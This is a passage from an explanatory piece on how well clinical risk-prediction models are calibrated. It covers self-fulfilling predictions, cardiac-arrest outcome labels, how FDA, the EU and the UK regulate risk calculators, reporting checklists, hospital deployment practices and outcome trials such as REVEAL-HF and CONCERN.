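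A hospital that strictly follows a risk threshold also produces some evidence about the benefit of treatment. If the threshold is 10%, patients just above it are treated and patients just below it aren't, although they are otherwise much alike, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of treatment at that level of risk. The effect is harder to estimate if the model or threshold changes over time. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) deals with this by recalculating each new patient's risk under the earlier models and thresholds, and comparing the patient with earlier ones whose risks were similar. The method provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a more direct option, a hold-out group that doesn't receive the treatment the model recommends. Outcomes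 in this group show the untreated risk directly, but withholding treatment is hard to justify when doctors already have good reason to think it works.

### Predictions that doctors make come true

When doctors act on a prediction, they change the outcomes later used to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used this way can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

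Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. It trains a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The figures below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

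| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before, all treated | Survival after, only slow-growing treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

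A model that helps patients can also appear to perform worse once doctors treat the patients it identifies as high-risk. Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without treatment, 100 patients each have a 30% risk and another 100 each have a 10% risk. Doctors then give the first group a drug that halves their risk. There are 15 fewer events, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so the hospital might withdraw the model even though it was helping.

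A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy case, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and still calibrated after doctors start using it, then for every type of patient, either treatment has not changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. Such a model was useless for the treatment decision because using it neither improved nor worsened that outcome.

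A calibrated model can still harm patients when doctors use it, because the proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If doctors begin giving a drug that has no effect on survival, the survival predictions stay calibrated while patients suffer the side effects.

The proof also requires the *same* model to be calibrated before and after. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital notices the error and recalibrates the model, which now predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. This prediction is exactly right as long as the hospital withholds treatment from these patients. The model is calibrated and its AUC is 0.71, but using it still causes 20 extra deaths in every 200 patients. Further checks would confirm the 20%, and the hospital's new data would not show that radiotherapy could double these patients' survival rate.

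Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not extreme. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown, and the only reliable way to find out is to compare patient outcomes with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

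### After a cardiac arrest

The problem is worst when the decision is whether to continue life support. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest reach hospital in a coma. If the doctors and family judge recovery hopeless and withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the judgement was right.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients from one hospital centre. For 1,429 of them, the outcome under continued treatment is unknowable, because doctors withdrew life support or another event intervened, such as organ failure or a second arrest. Of the other 1,068 patients, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

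Both simple ways to train a model on these records are bad. Counting the 1,429 patients as failures trains it to predict when doctors give up on a patient. Leaving them out trains it on a group in which 68% recovered, whereas doctors had often judged the excluded patients to have very little chance of recovery.

Shen and colleagues had a third source of information. Three to five experts had reviewed each unknowable case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and survived with continued treatment. The researchers then trained networks that each gave these estimates a different weight.

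| Weight on the experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from the experts, unknowable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

(The researchers also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes in the second and third networks.)

The networks have practically identical AUCs but produce different probabilities. Among patients whose outcome was known, giving everyone the average chance of 68% would have produced a Brier score of 0.218. The moderately weighted network scored slightly worse than that, and the strongly weighted one scored far worse. The network that gave no weight to the experts' estimates had the best Brier score, but its predictions for patients with unknowable outcomes were typically tens of percentage points from those estimates.

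Discussions about stopping treatment can depend on very small probabilities, and Shen and colleagues treat a 1% chance of recovery as the important threshold. By the formula H/(H + B), a 1% threshold implies that withdrawing treatment from someone who would have recovered is 99 times as bad as continuing it for someone who won't. The strongly weighted network is especially risky near that threshold because it pushed its estimates for nearly everyone towards zero, including patients whom every expert had put above 1%. This is partly why it came closest to the experts on average.

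The experts' estimates may also be wrong. If experts are too pessimistic about a group of patients and doctors stop treatment as a result, everyone in the group dies and the pessimism looks justified. A model that predicted a less than 1% chance of recovery for these patients would appear well calibrated. To test that prediction, doctors would have to continue treating many patients they believed had no chance. Even if none of 300 such patients recovered, the result would only just rule out a true recovery rate of 1%.

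For a patient whose outcome would be unknowable, these networks can at most predict what experts would guess. Practice varies between doctors and hospitals, so better evidence could come from hospitals that withdraw treatment later or less often. Until such evidence exists, a family told "less than 1%" should also be told how many similar patients continued treatment long enough for their outcomes to be known.

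## What regulators require

A company can sell some risk calculators in the United States without showing a regulator that their percentages are right. For others, the FDA requires the company to compare predicted and observed risks before sale. The rule depends mainly on what data the software uses and how quickly a doctor must act on its output.

### Which software FDA oversees

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated January 29, explains the four criteria that such software has to meet:

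1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without issuing a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction.
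4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Allix5 analyzes mammograms, Anumana's software analyzes ECGs and Ceribell's analyzes brain waves, so all three are devices regardless of their output. Software that uses numbers from a patient's record can also fail the first criterion. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but FDA treats both a continuous glucose monitor's readings and hourly pulse and oxygen measurements as patterns.

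A model that needs only a patient's age, blood pressure and a few laboratory results can meet the first two criteria. Until this year it would have failed the third, because FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as giving a specific output. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in their legal commentary, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, that the new version drops this sentence.

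In the new guidance, however, FDA says only that it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single output, if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It does not say that a risk score meets all the criteria. An official confirmed at FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that this policy covers single risk scores. For developers, the policy has the same effect as an exemption, but Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA can withdraw it.

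The guidance gives examples on both sides of the line.

| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same, but within the next 24 hours | Oversees it as a device |
| The same, but also using genetic variants of no established relevance | Oversees it as a device |
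| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | Oversees it as a device |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alarm | Oversees it as a device |

The 24-hour prediction fails the fourth criterion because a doctor would not have time to consider where the number came from. FDA is concerned that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. At the town hall, the official added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still pass. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that FDA never says how long a prediction's horizon must be to pass.

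Time pressure is a sensible reason for closer oversight, but even a doctor with plenty of time can't tell by looking at a ten-year risk whether it is double what it should be. The table's first example uses the same kind of information as the version of the Framingham score that would have selected nearly twice as many British men for treatment as QRISK2. A calculator like that version could probably now reach American doctors without FDA review. The guidance recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language, so that doctors can judge whether they apply to their patients. It doesn't call for calibration, and FDA would not normally check the description before sale. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they too warn that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients.

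These rules are poorly suited to models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

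### Breast cancer and sepsis: two orders compared

When FDA authorises the first device of a new type, its order sets *special controls*, which later devices of that type also have to meet. FDA (2024) issued such an order for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that uses up to 22 items from a patient's record to produce a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. The table compares that order with the one FDA issued for Allix5 in 2025.

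| Subject | Breast cancer risk software | Sepsis software |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | Discrimination and calibration | Objective measures, "e.g." sensitivity, specificity, predictive values or likelihood ratios |
| Scores across the range | Agreement between predicted and observed risk, across the risks expected in the intended population | Monotonicity of any output presented as a risk score |
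| Subgroups | Discrimination and calibration by site, demographic group and imaging system | Subgroup analyses, with no measure named |
| Changes in the input | Reproducibility across equipment, settings and patient position | Reproducibility when inputs change slightly, and tests with inputs missing |
| Users' understanding | Labelling and monitoring | A study showing that users can interpret the results correctly |
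| Information for users | Test results, limitations and a summary of current performance | Test results, limitations and how to interpret the output, with the key information shown beside it |

FDA's order for the breast cancer software explicitly requires calibration and lists inaccurate calibration among the risks to health, but it sets no maximum error. The manufacturer chooses the performance goals and must justify them clinically. FDA authorised Allix5 even though its highest predictions were too high for women without a current cancer.

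A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 3% from this type of software can therefore infer that the manufacturer has compared the software's predictions with actual cancer rates, at low and high risks and in the main patient groups. The label should show where the two differed. The doctor still has to check the label, because authorisation alone doesn't mean that 3% is right for every group.

The sepsis order doesn't mention calibration. It requires monotonicity but doesn't define the term. Monotonicity presumably means that a higher score should never go with a lower risk, but since it appears under non-clinical testing, it could also mean that the score should move in a consistent direction as a measurement gets worse. On either reading, a monotonic score can be far from a probability. If patients with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 had sepsis rates of 2%, 5%, 9% and 15%, risk would rise with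 the score, but anyone who read the scores as percentages would overestimate the risk at least fivefold.

The difference may be due to what the manufacturers claim. The Allix5 order describes the output as a "percentage probability", while the sepsis order mentions only a score and a category. It is reasonable to require calibration only when a number is presented as a probability. But a busy doctor may not notice the distinction, so the sepsis order's rules on interpretation are especially important. The sepsis order is stricter on this point than the Allix5 order, which doesn't list a study of users among its controls.

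### Reading the four sepsis categories

Prenosis validated the ImmunoScore on 746 patients, whom the software sorted into its four categories. If the label gives the positive predictive value for each category, readers can see how often patients in that category had the condition, which they can't learn from the score alone.

Those frequencies would be fairly rough. If the 746 patients were spread evenly, each category would contain about 187, and an observed sepsis rate of 20% in one of them would have a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. Patients within a category also differ, and the category's rate does not show whether those near the top have a higher risk than those near the bottom.

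They also apply to a narrow population. The FDA authorised the software for emergency department and hospital patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The prediction covers sepsis that is present or develops within 24 hours of the assessment. Running the software on every inpatient would include many people at much lower risk.

A likelihood ratio can help with this. Suppose patients with sepsis are four times as likely to land in the top category as patients without it. In a hospital where 20% of tested patients have sepsis, the odds of sepsis are 0.25. Multiplying by four gives odds of 1, so the risk in the top category is 50%. If only 5% have sepsis, the risk is about 17%. Like other corrections for prevalence, this can fail if the hospitals differ in more than how common sepsis is, as they did with Epic's model.

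So a doctor can use an ImmunoScore category to judge who is at higher risk and look up how often patients in that category had sepsis in the study. The order does not justify reading the score as a percentage.

### ArteraAI Breast: printing the observed rate

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast describes software that analyses scanned slides of a tumour that surgeons have removed, along with the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. (A 510(k) is the route to market for a device similar to one already on sale, in this case Artera's prostate cancer software.) ArteraAI Breast gives a score, a low- or high-risk label, and the risk of distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) within five and ten years.

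The software sorts the network's score into one of four bins. The risk it prints is how often the cancer spread among validation patients in that bin.

| Score | Risk group | Patients | Spread within 5 years (95% interval) | Spread within 10 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | Low | 463 | 0.4% (0.1–1.7%) | 2.1% (0.9–4.9%) |
| 25 to 30 | Low | 364 | 1.4% (0.6–3.4%) | 3.5% (1.8–6.9%) |
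| Above 30, below 50 | High | 341 | 6.6% (4.4–9.9%) | 13.1% (9.2–18.6%) |
| 50 or more | High | 103 | 15.6% (9.8–24.1%) | 27.7% (19.0–39.3%) |

The patient's report is unusually clear about the source of this percentage, calling it the observed risk in the clinical validation dataset. But the rates were calculated from the 1,271 patients in that dataset and match them by construction, so testing calibration would take another group of patients. FDA's summary mainly shows that the high-risk group did worse than average and the low-risk group did better, which is evidence of ranking rather than calibration.

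The bins also make the five-year risk jump from 1.4% at a score of 30.0 to 6.6% at 30.1, while patients with scores of 31 and 49 both get 6.6%. In a reproducibility test, three laboratories scanned the same 50 samples on five different days. With one type of scanner, only three samples changed risk group. But one of these was low-risk in all five scans at one laboratory and high-risk in all five at another. At the third, it was low-risk three times and high-risk twice. The report for the same tumour could therefore give a five-year risk of either 1.4% or 6.6%.

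FDA allows ArteraAI Breast to assist physicians with "prognostic risk-based decisions", alongside other clinical facts, whereas Allix5 is not meant to inform cancer treatment. Those decisions could include whether to add chemotherapy, for which a doctor would want to know the patient's risk *without* it. The validation patients had all received hormone-blocking treatment, and at least 23% had also had chemotherapy, so the printed risks describe a mix of patients treated with and without chemotherapy. Among high-risk patients, the cancer spread within ten years in 17.0% of those who had chemotherapy and 12.4% of those who had only hormone treatment. Doctors tend to give chemotherapy to patients they are more worried about, so this difference doesn't mean that chemotherapy did harm.

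The developers chose the boundary between low and high risk so that each group would have enough patients for later validation and be clinically interpretable. They did not set it by weighing treatment's benefits against its harms.

In the high-risk group, the ten-year rate was 20.1% for White patients (95% interval 15.3% to 26.3%) and 6.4% for African American patients (2.4% to 16.1%). An African American patient in this group would still see a printed risk of at least 13.1%. The group included only 63 African American patients, and the cancer spread in four of them. The difference could therefore partly be chance, but it is a good reason to collect more data before treating the printed number as equally reliable for everyone.

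### Heart software that suggests a "likelihood"

In September 2026, FDA formally published its rules for software that flags possible heart disease from routine tests. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists the Federal Register notice under September 10. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the order took effect the next day, but that the classification has applied since August 3, 2023. The classification began with Viz HCM, which checks ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle.

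FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls that manufacturers must meet. They must test the software at three or more sites that did not supply training data, report measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and study whether users might misinterpret the output. The controls don't mention calibration.

That is defensible for software that only flags patients. But FDA's *Product Classification* for coronary artery disease software in this category allows the output to address the disease's "presence, absence, or likelihood". Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* also lists software that predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation. A manufacturer could therefore display something close to a probability under rules that don't require probabilities to be calibrated.

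The Viz HCM study shows how misleading such a number could be. Of the 3,196 test ECGs, 291 (9.1%) came from patients with the disease. The software flagged 224 ECGs, 199 of them (89%) correctly. The disease is much rarer in ordinary use, so FDA's summary gives the positive predictive value at a prevalence of 0.2%, where only 13.7% of flags would be correct. FDA accepted this low value because the disease is hard to diagnose and follow-up tests carry little risk. If the software had displayed probabilities calibrated to the test sample, a patient shown 50% in ordinary use would have had a real risk of about 2%.

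### Checking the numbers after sale

The breast cancer and sepsis orders impose almost identical duties after sale. Manufacturers must monitor performance in real use, look for the causes of any change, assess the effect on safety and tell users how the device currently performs. The breast cancer software's label must also combine the original test results with data from this monitoring.

Neither order specifies which measures to monitor or how often. The breast cancer order strongly implies monitoring calibration, since the manufacturer has to establish it before sale. A sepsis software company could more easily argue that tracking sensitivity and predictive values is enough. The controls in the Viz HCM decision don't include a monitoring plan.

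Monitoring a long-term risk is also slow. The FDA authorised Allix5 on May 30, 2025, so nobody can have complete five-year results from mammograms taken after that date until mid-2030. Cancer rates after one or two years could reveal a large error, if the company knows what rates to expect then. Sepsis outcomes are available within days, although the alerts can distort them.

Manufacturers must also report serious harm involving their devices, but these reports are poorly suited to finding bad calibration, which can be seen only across many patients with similar predictions.

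Some devices change after sale under a plan that FDA approved in advance. Artera's plan lets it add new slide scanners if they pass the same kind of tests as the existing ones. Those tests can show that a new scanner gives similar scores, but not that the risks attached to the scores are still right for today's patients.

### Percentages from generative AI

On August 18, the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models (FDA, 2026). The agency is inviting comments on how to assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. A discussion paper creates no new duties, so the same rules apply to a language model that writes "20% risk of stroke" as to other software.

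At the March town hall, an FDA official said that software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it gives professionals enough information to review the basis for its recommendations. A model that predicts a long-term risk from a few accepted facts might therefore fall outside FDA oversight, as a conventional calculator can. But a doctor can confirm every fact and guideline in the explanation and still not know whether 20 in 100 such patients have a stroke. Testing these percentages against outcomes seems at least as important as letting doctors read the reasoning, because a small change in the patient's description can greatly alter how well the percentages are calibrated.

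### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to diagnose or predict disease, and has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. For these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. Hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

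The regulation requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose. Manufacturers have to state the limits of that accuracy and have clinical evidence for their claims. These requirements imply calibration when a manufacturer claims that its program gives a patient's probability of disease, because percentages that are several times too high are hardly accurate enough for that purpose. But the regulation doesn't mention calibration or set an acceptable error, so a lot depends on what the notified body asks for.

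Manufacturers have to keep collecting data on a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. They must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for higher classes. The data could reveal that a model has drifted, but only if the manufacturer compares the model's predictions with outcomes.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers will have to use suitably representative data, state the system's accuracy and the measures used, and give users the information they need to interpret its output. They will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not specify which accuracy measures to use, so a manufacturer could report an AUC without a calibration plot.

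As of December 2026, these duties do not apply to AI medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the original start date of August 2, 2027 to August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules derived from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The British rules put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The same prediction model can therefore need an outside assessment in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

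The British rules require devices to perform as the manufacturer intends, and devices with a measuring function to be sufficiently accurate. Whether calculating a future risk counts as measuring is debatable. At most, the rules imply a requirement for calibration, and they do so more weakly than the EU rules.

Since June 16, 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. These rules don't specify calibration checks either. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which enforces them, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

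### What health-record companies have to disclose

Many predictions reach American doctors through electronic health records, some of them from tools that the record company supplies. A federal rule, HTI-1, addresses these tools through the certification programme for health-record software. From January 1, 2025, it required companies with certified products to give users information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose and output, the patients in its training data, known risks, results of validity and fairness tests, and plans for monitoring and updates.

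The rule requires disclosure but doesn't set a minimum performance or specify which measure of validity to use, so one company can publish a calibration plot and another only an AUC. If no external validation results are available, the company can say so. A hospital can then still see which evidence is missing before anyone acts on the percentage.

In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on software companies. A hospital that relies on the disclosures should check whether the change is final, and can ask for the same information in its contract either way. The disclosures matter most for long-term risk calculators that FDA chooses not to regulate, where they may be the only calibration evidence a hospital can see without running its own study.

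## What clinicians and hospitals ask for

Regulators leave many risk calculators unchecked, so much of the judging is left to journal editors, guideline panels and hospitals. They can use two checklists, written by overlapping groups of researchers. TRIPOD+AI lists what a study should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers decide how much to trust it.

### What the two checklists ask

| Subject | What researchers should report (TRIPOD+AI) | What readers should ask (PROBAST+AI) |
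|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Every performance measure and plot they used, and why, "eg" discrimination, calibration and clinical utility | Did the researchers evaluate performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit? |
| Rebalanced training data | Why and how they rebalanced, and any later recalibration | Did the developers recalibrate? Did the test data keep their natural proportions? |
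| Thresholds | The reason for any classification, and how they chose the thresholds | No separate question |
| Sample size | How they arrived at it, and why it is sufficient | Is there evidence that it was reasonable? |
| Participants | Who was eligible, and results with confidence intervals for key subgroups | Do the inclusions and exclusions leave a representative group? |
| Treatment | What treatments participants received, and how the analysis dealt with them | No separate question |

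Collins and colleagues wrote TRIPOD+AI to make studies transparent, and they state that it neither prescribes methods nor measures quality. Researchers who calculated only an AUC could comply by saying so, and readers would at least see that evidence on calibration is missing. Collins and colleagues also warn that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". For example, the same score from Epic's sepsis model corresponded to different risks in different health systems.

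The quality questions come from *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Readers use the answers to rate how well the model was developed, the risk that its reported performance is biased, and how well the study fits their own patients. The smartwatch study of diabetes would do badly on the question about exclusions, because the researchers left out 153 people with pre-diabetes. The heart model that reported a 9% risk as 28% passes the question on rebalancing only because its developers refitted the scores afterwards.

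PROBAST+AI is weakest on thresholds. A reader can insist on net benefit, which requires choosing a threshold, but none of the tool's questions cover whether that choice made medical sense. Readers also have to rely largely on their own knowledge of calibration to interpret the word "appropriately".

Neither checklist sets a pass mark, and neither does the wider literature. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found no agreement on how many validations are enough and no minimum level of discrimination or calibration. Only decision measures such as net benefit can give a minimum, because they account for what doctors will do with the prediction. Some of the papers argue that poor discrimination is worse than poor calibration, since recalibration can fix poor calibration.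 That is true for a hospital with the data to recalibrate, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to interpret a prediction before the model has been recalibrated.

### Before a guideline names a model

Guideline panels have more influence than any checklist, because doctors tend to use the model that the guideline names. The American Joint Committee on Cancer, which publishes the main system for staging tumours, set out its criteria for survival models in 2016. A model had to meet 13 conditions, including external validation, a published measure of discrimination, and a comparison of predicted and observed survival across the range of predictions in the external data. Researchers also had to define the moment from which survival is counted, use only facts known at that moment, and state which treatments the patients had received. The committee excluded a model for any of three faults: the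 validation data had few events, many patients had almost no follow-up, or nobody had reported how many values were missing.

These conditions cover most of what a reader needs to trust a percentage. They don't include a treatment threshold, which panels usually set separately, using trials of the treatment, as in the American statin guideline.

A panel can also say which patients should not get a risk estimate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, recommends QRISK3 for estimating ten-year cardiovascular risk. But it tells doctors not to use a risk calculator for people with type 1 diabetes or an inherited form of very high cholesterol, whose risk is already high. It also warns that calculators underestimate risk in some groups, such as people with severe mental illness.

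Guideline panels sometimes reject a whole category of models. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment. Arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose 1% of patients will die by suicide and a tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Only about 4% of the patients it flags will die by suicide, and a service that helped only flagged patients would deny help to a fifth of the patients who will die this way.

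### Running a model silently

A hospital has to answer some questions that no published study can, such as whether its own laboratory results reach the software in time. It can do this by running the model silently, meaning the software scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. According to *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models for sepsis after abdominal surgery, a silent phase can test whether data arrive in real time, how many alerts staff would get and how well the model predicts on live data. It can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

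Mass General Brigham's silent test of Epic's second sepsis model, published in 2026, showed that staff could use the scores to rank patients but could not read them as probabilities.

Few hospitals have as much data as Mass General Brigham, whose test covered about 5,800 sepsis cases under the most common definition. A hospital with 3,000 annual admissions and the same sepsis rate would see 87 cases a year. That is enough to estimate the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 21%, but not to draw a reliable calibration curve. Such a hospital could share data with similar hospitals, or use the score only to rank patients.

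### Setting the threshold to the staff available

The hospital then has to choose a cut-off that produces no more alerts than its staff can handle. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model could each choose a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the number of alerts this would produce, calculated from their published rates.

| Health system | Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | Cases caught | Patients flagged | Flagged for each case caught |
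|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 59 | 35 | 272 | 7.7 |
| Oregon | 71 | 43 | 164 | 3.8 |
| Emory | 37 | 22 | 89 | 4.0 |
| MetroHealth | 22 | 13 | 66 | 5.0 |

If a response team could see 90 flagged patients per 1,000 encounters, Emory and MetroHealth could use these cut-offs, but Michigan would have to raise its cut-off and miss more cases. A hospital that copies another's sensitivity target without counting its own alerts could therefore give its nurses three or four times as much work as it expected.

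The risk threshold that staff have capacity for can differ from the one that harms and benefits justify. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, but staff have time only for patients above 25%. Patients between 10% and 25% miss out on useful care, and managers should count that as a staff shortage. Even if staff have time to spare, they shouldn't treat patients below 10%.

*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review of diagnostic and predictive tools, recommends treating adoption as a change in how the hospital delivers care, not as a software purchase. Before launch, the hospital should link the model's output to a clear clinical action and check that it has the staff to monitor the model, look for drift and recalibrate.

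### Who is responsible afterwards

Someone has to notice when a model's probabilities become inaccurate. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that several groups were accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Sharing responsibility brings in more expertise, but each group may assume that another is checking the model.

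Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), proposes an explicit agreement in which the developer makes specific claims about performance, the health system has them verified, and both know in advance what counts as a breach. The minimum package includes evidence of calibration, overall and in subgroups. Kelly admits that many of the measures have no accepted limit, and suggests treating a statistically significant rise in calibration error since launch as one possible breach.

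Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, that rule gives a result that depends too heavily on the number of patients. It would be better to agree on an error large enough to change treatment, such as an observed rate below 5% among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, and then work out how long the hospital would need to detect it.

### How many hospitals check

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness in 2025. Of those hospitals, 74% had at least one model from the company that supplied their health-record software.

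Local checks are less common. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy on their own data in 2023. The 44% in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* comes from the same research and appears to be the share that evaluated them for bias.

The figures were higher in the 2024 survey. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 71% had evaluated all or most of them, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) reports 58% for monitoring after launch in the same year, possibly because it counts all hospitals, including those without predictive AI. About 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in 2024, and 79% of 71% is 56%,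 which is close to the reported 58%.

None of these surveys shows how many hospitals check calibration. Their questions were about accuracy, so a hospital that had calculated only an AUC could answer yes.

### Trials that measured what happened to patients

Even after checking everything, a hospital doesn't yet know whether showing doctors the risk will help anyone. The REVEAL-HF trial tested this almost directly. According to MDedge, four centres affiliated with Yale University randomised adults hospitalised with acute heart failure. For half of them, the clinician entering orders got an alert with the patient's estimated risk of dying within 12 months, while the rest were treated without an alert.

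The trial included 3,124 patients. Death within a year or readmission within 30 days occurred in 38.9% of the alert group and 39.3% of the others, so the alert made practically no difference. According to AJMC, doctors referred more high-risk patients to palliative care, but equally in both groups. They may already have known which patients were most ill. The investigators said their results suggest "a limited utility of an information-alone approach".

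REVEAL-HF tested an alert that gave clinicians a probability but no set action to take. Its result can't show whether the number was useless or simply went unread, and the lead investigator, Tariq Ahmad, acknowledged that many clinicians may have ignored the alerts. The same doctors probably treated patients in both groups, so anything they learned from the alerts could have affected care in the comparison group.

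A trial of a hospital warning system called CONCERN had a much better result. The system predicts deterioration from signs that nurses are worried, such as extra measurements or notes at unusual times. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes a plan to randomise groups of patients at two sites and measure deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

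Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units, with 60,893 patient stays, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The rate of death was 36% lower in units with the system (95% interval 22% to 47%), and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, perhaps because staff recognised deteriorating patients sooner. The reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a display in the record, so a second trial would be valuable. Staff saw a green, yellow or red category, so the trial supports a warning within a nursing workflow but provides no evidence about showing a percentage.

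The same is true of a 2024 trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software read each patient's ECG and sent the doctor a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

Cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania tested a fuller workflow in 2020. They received weekly emails comparing their performance with that of colleagues, lists of patients with a high predicted risk of death, and text messages reminding them to talk to those patients about their wishes. They recorded these conversations in 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients, up from 3.6%. Because the trial combined predictions with peer comparisons and reminders, it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the predictions.

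### How doctors read a risk

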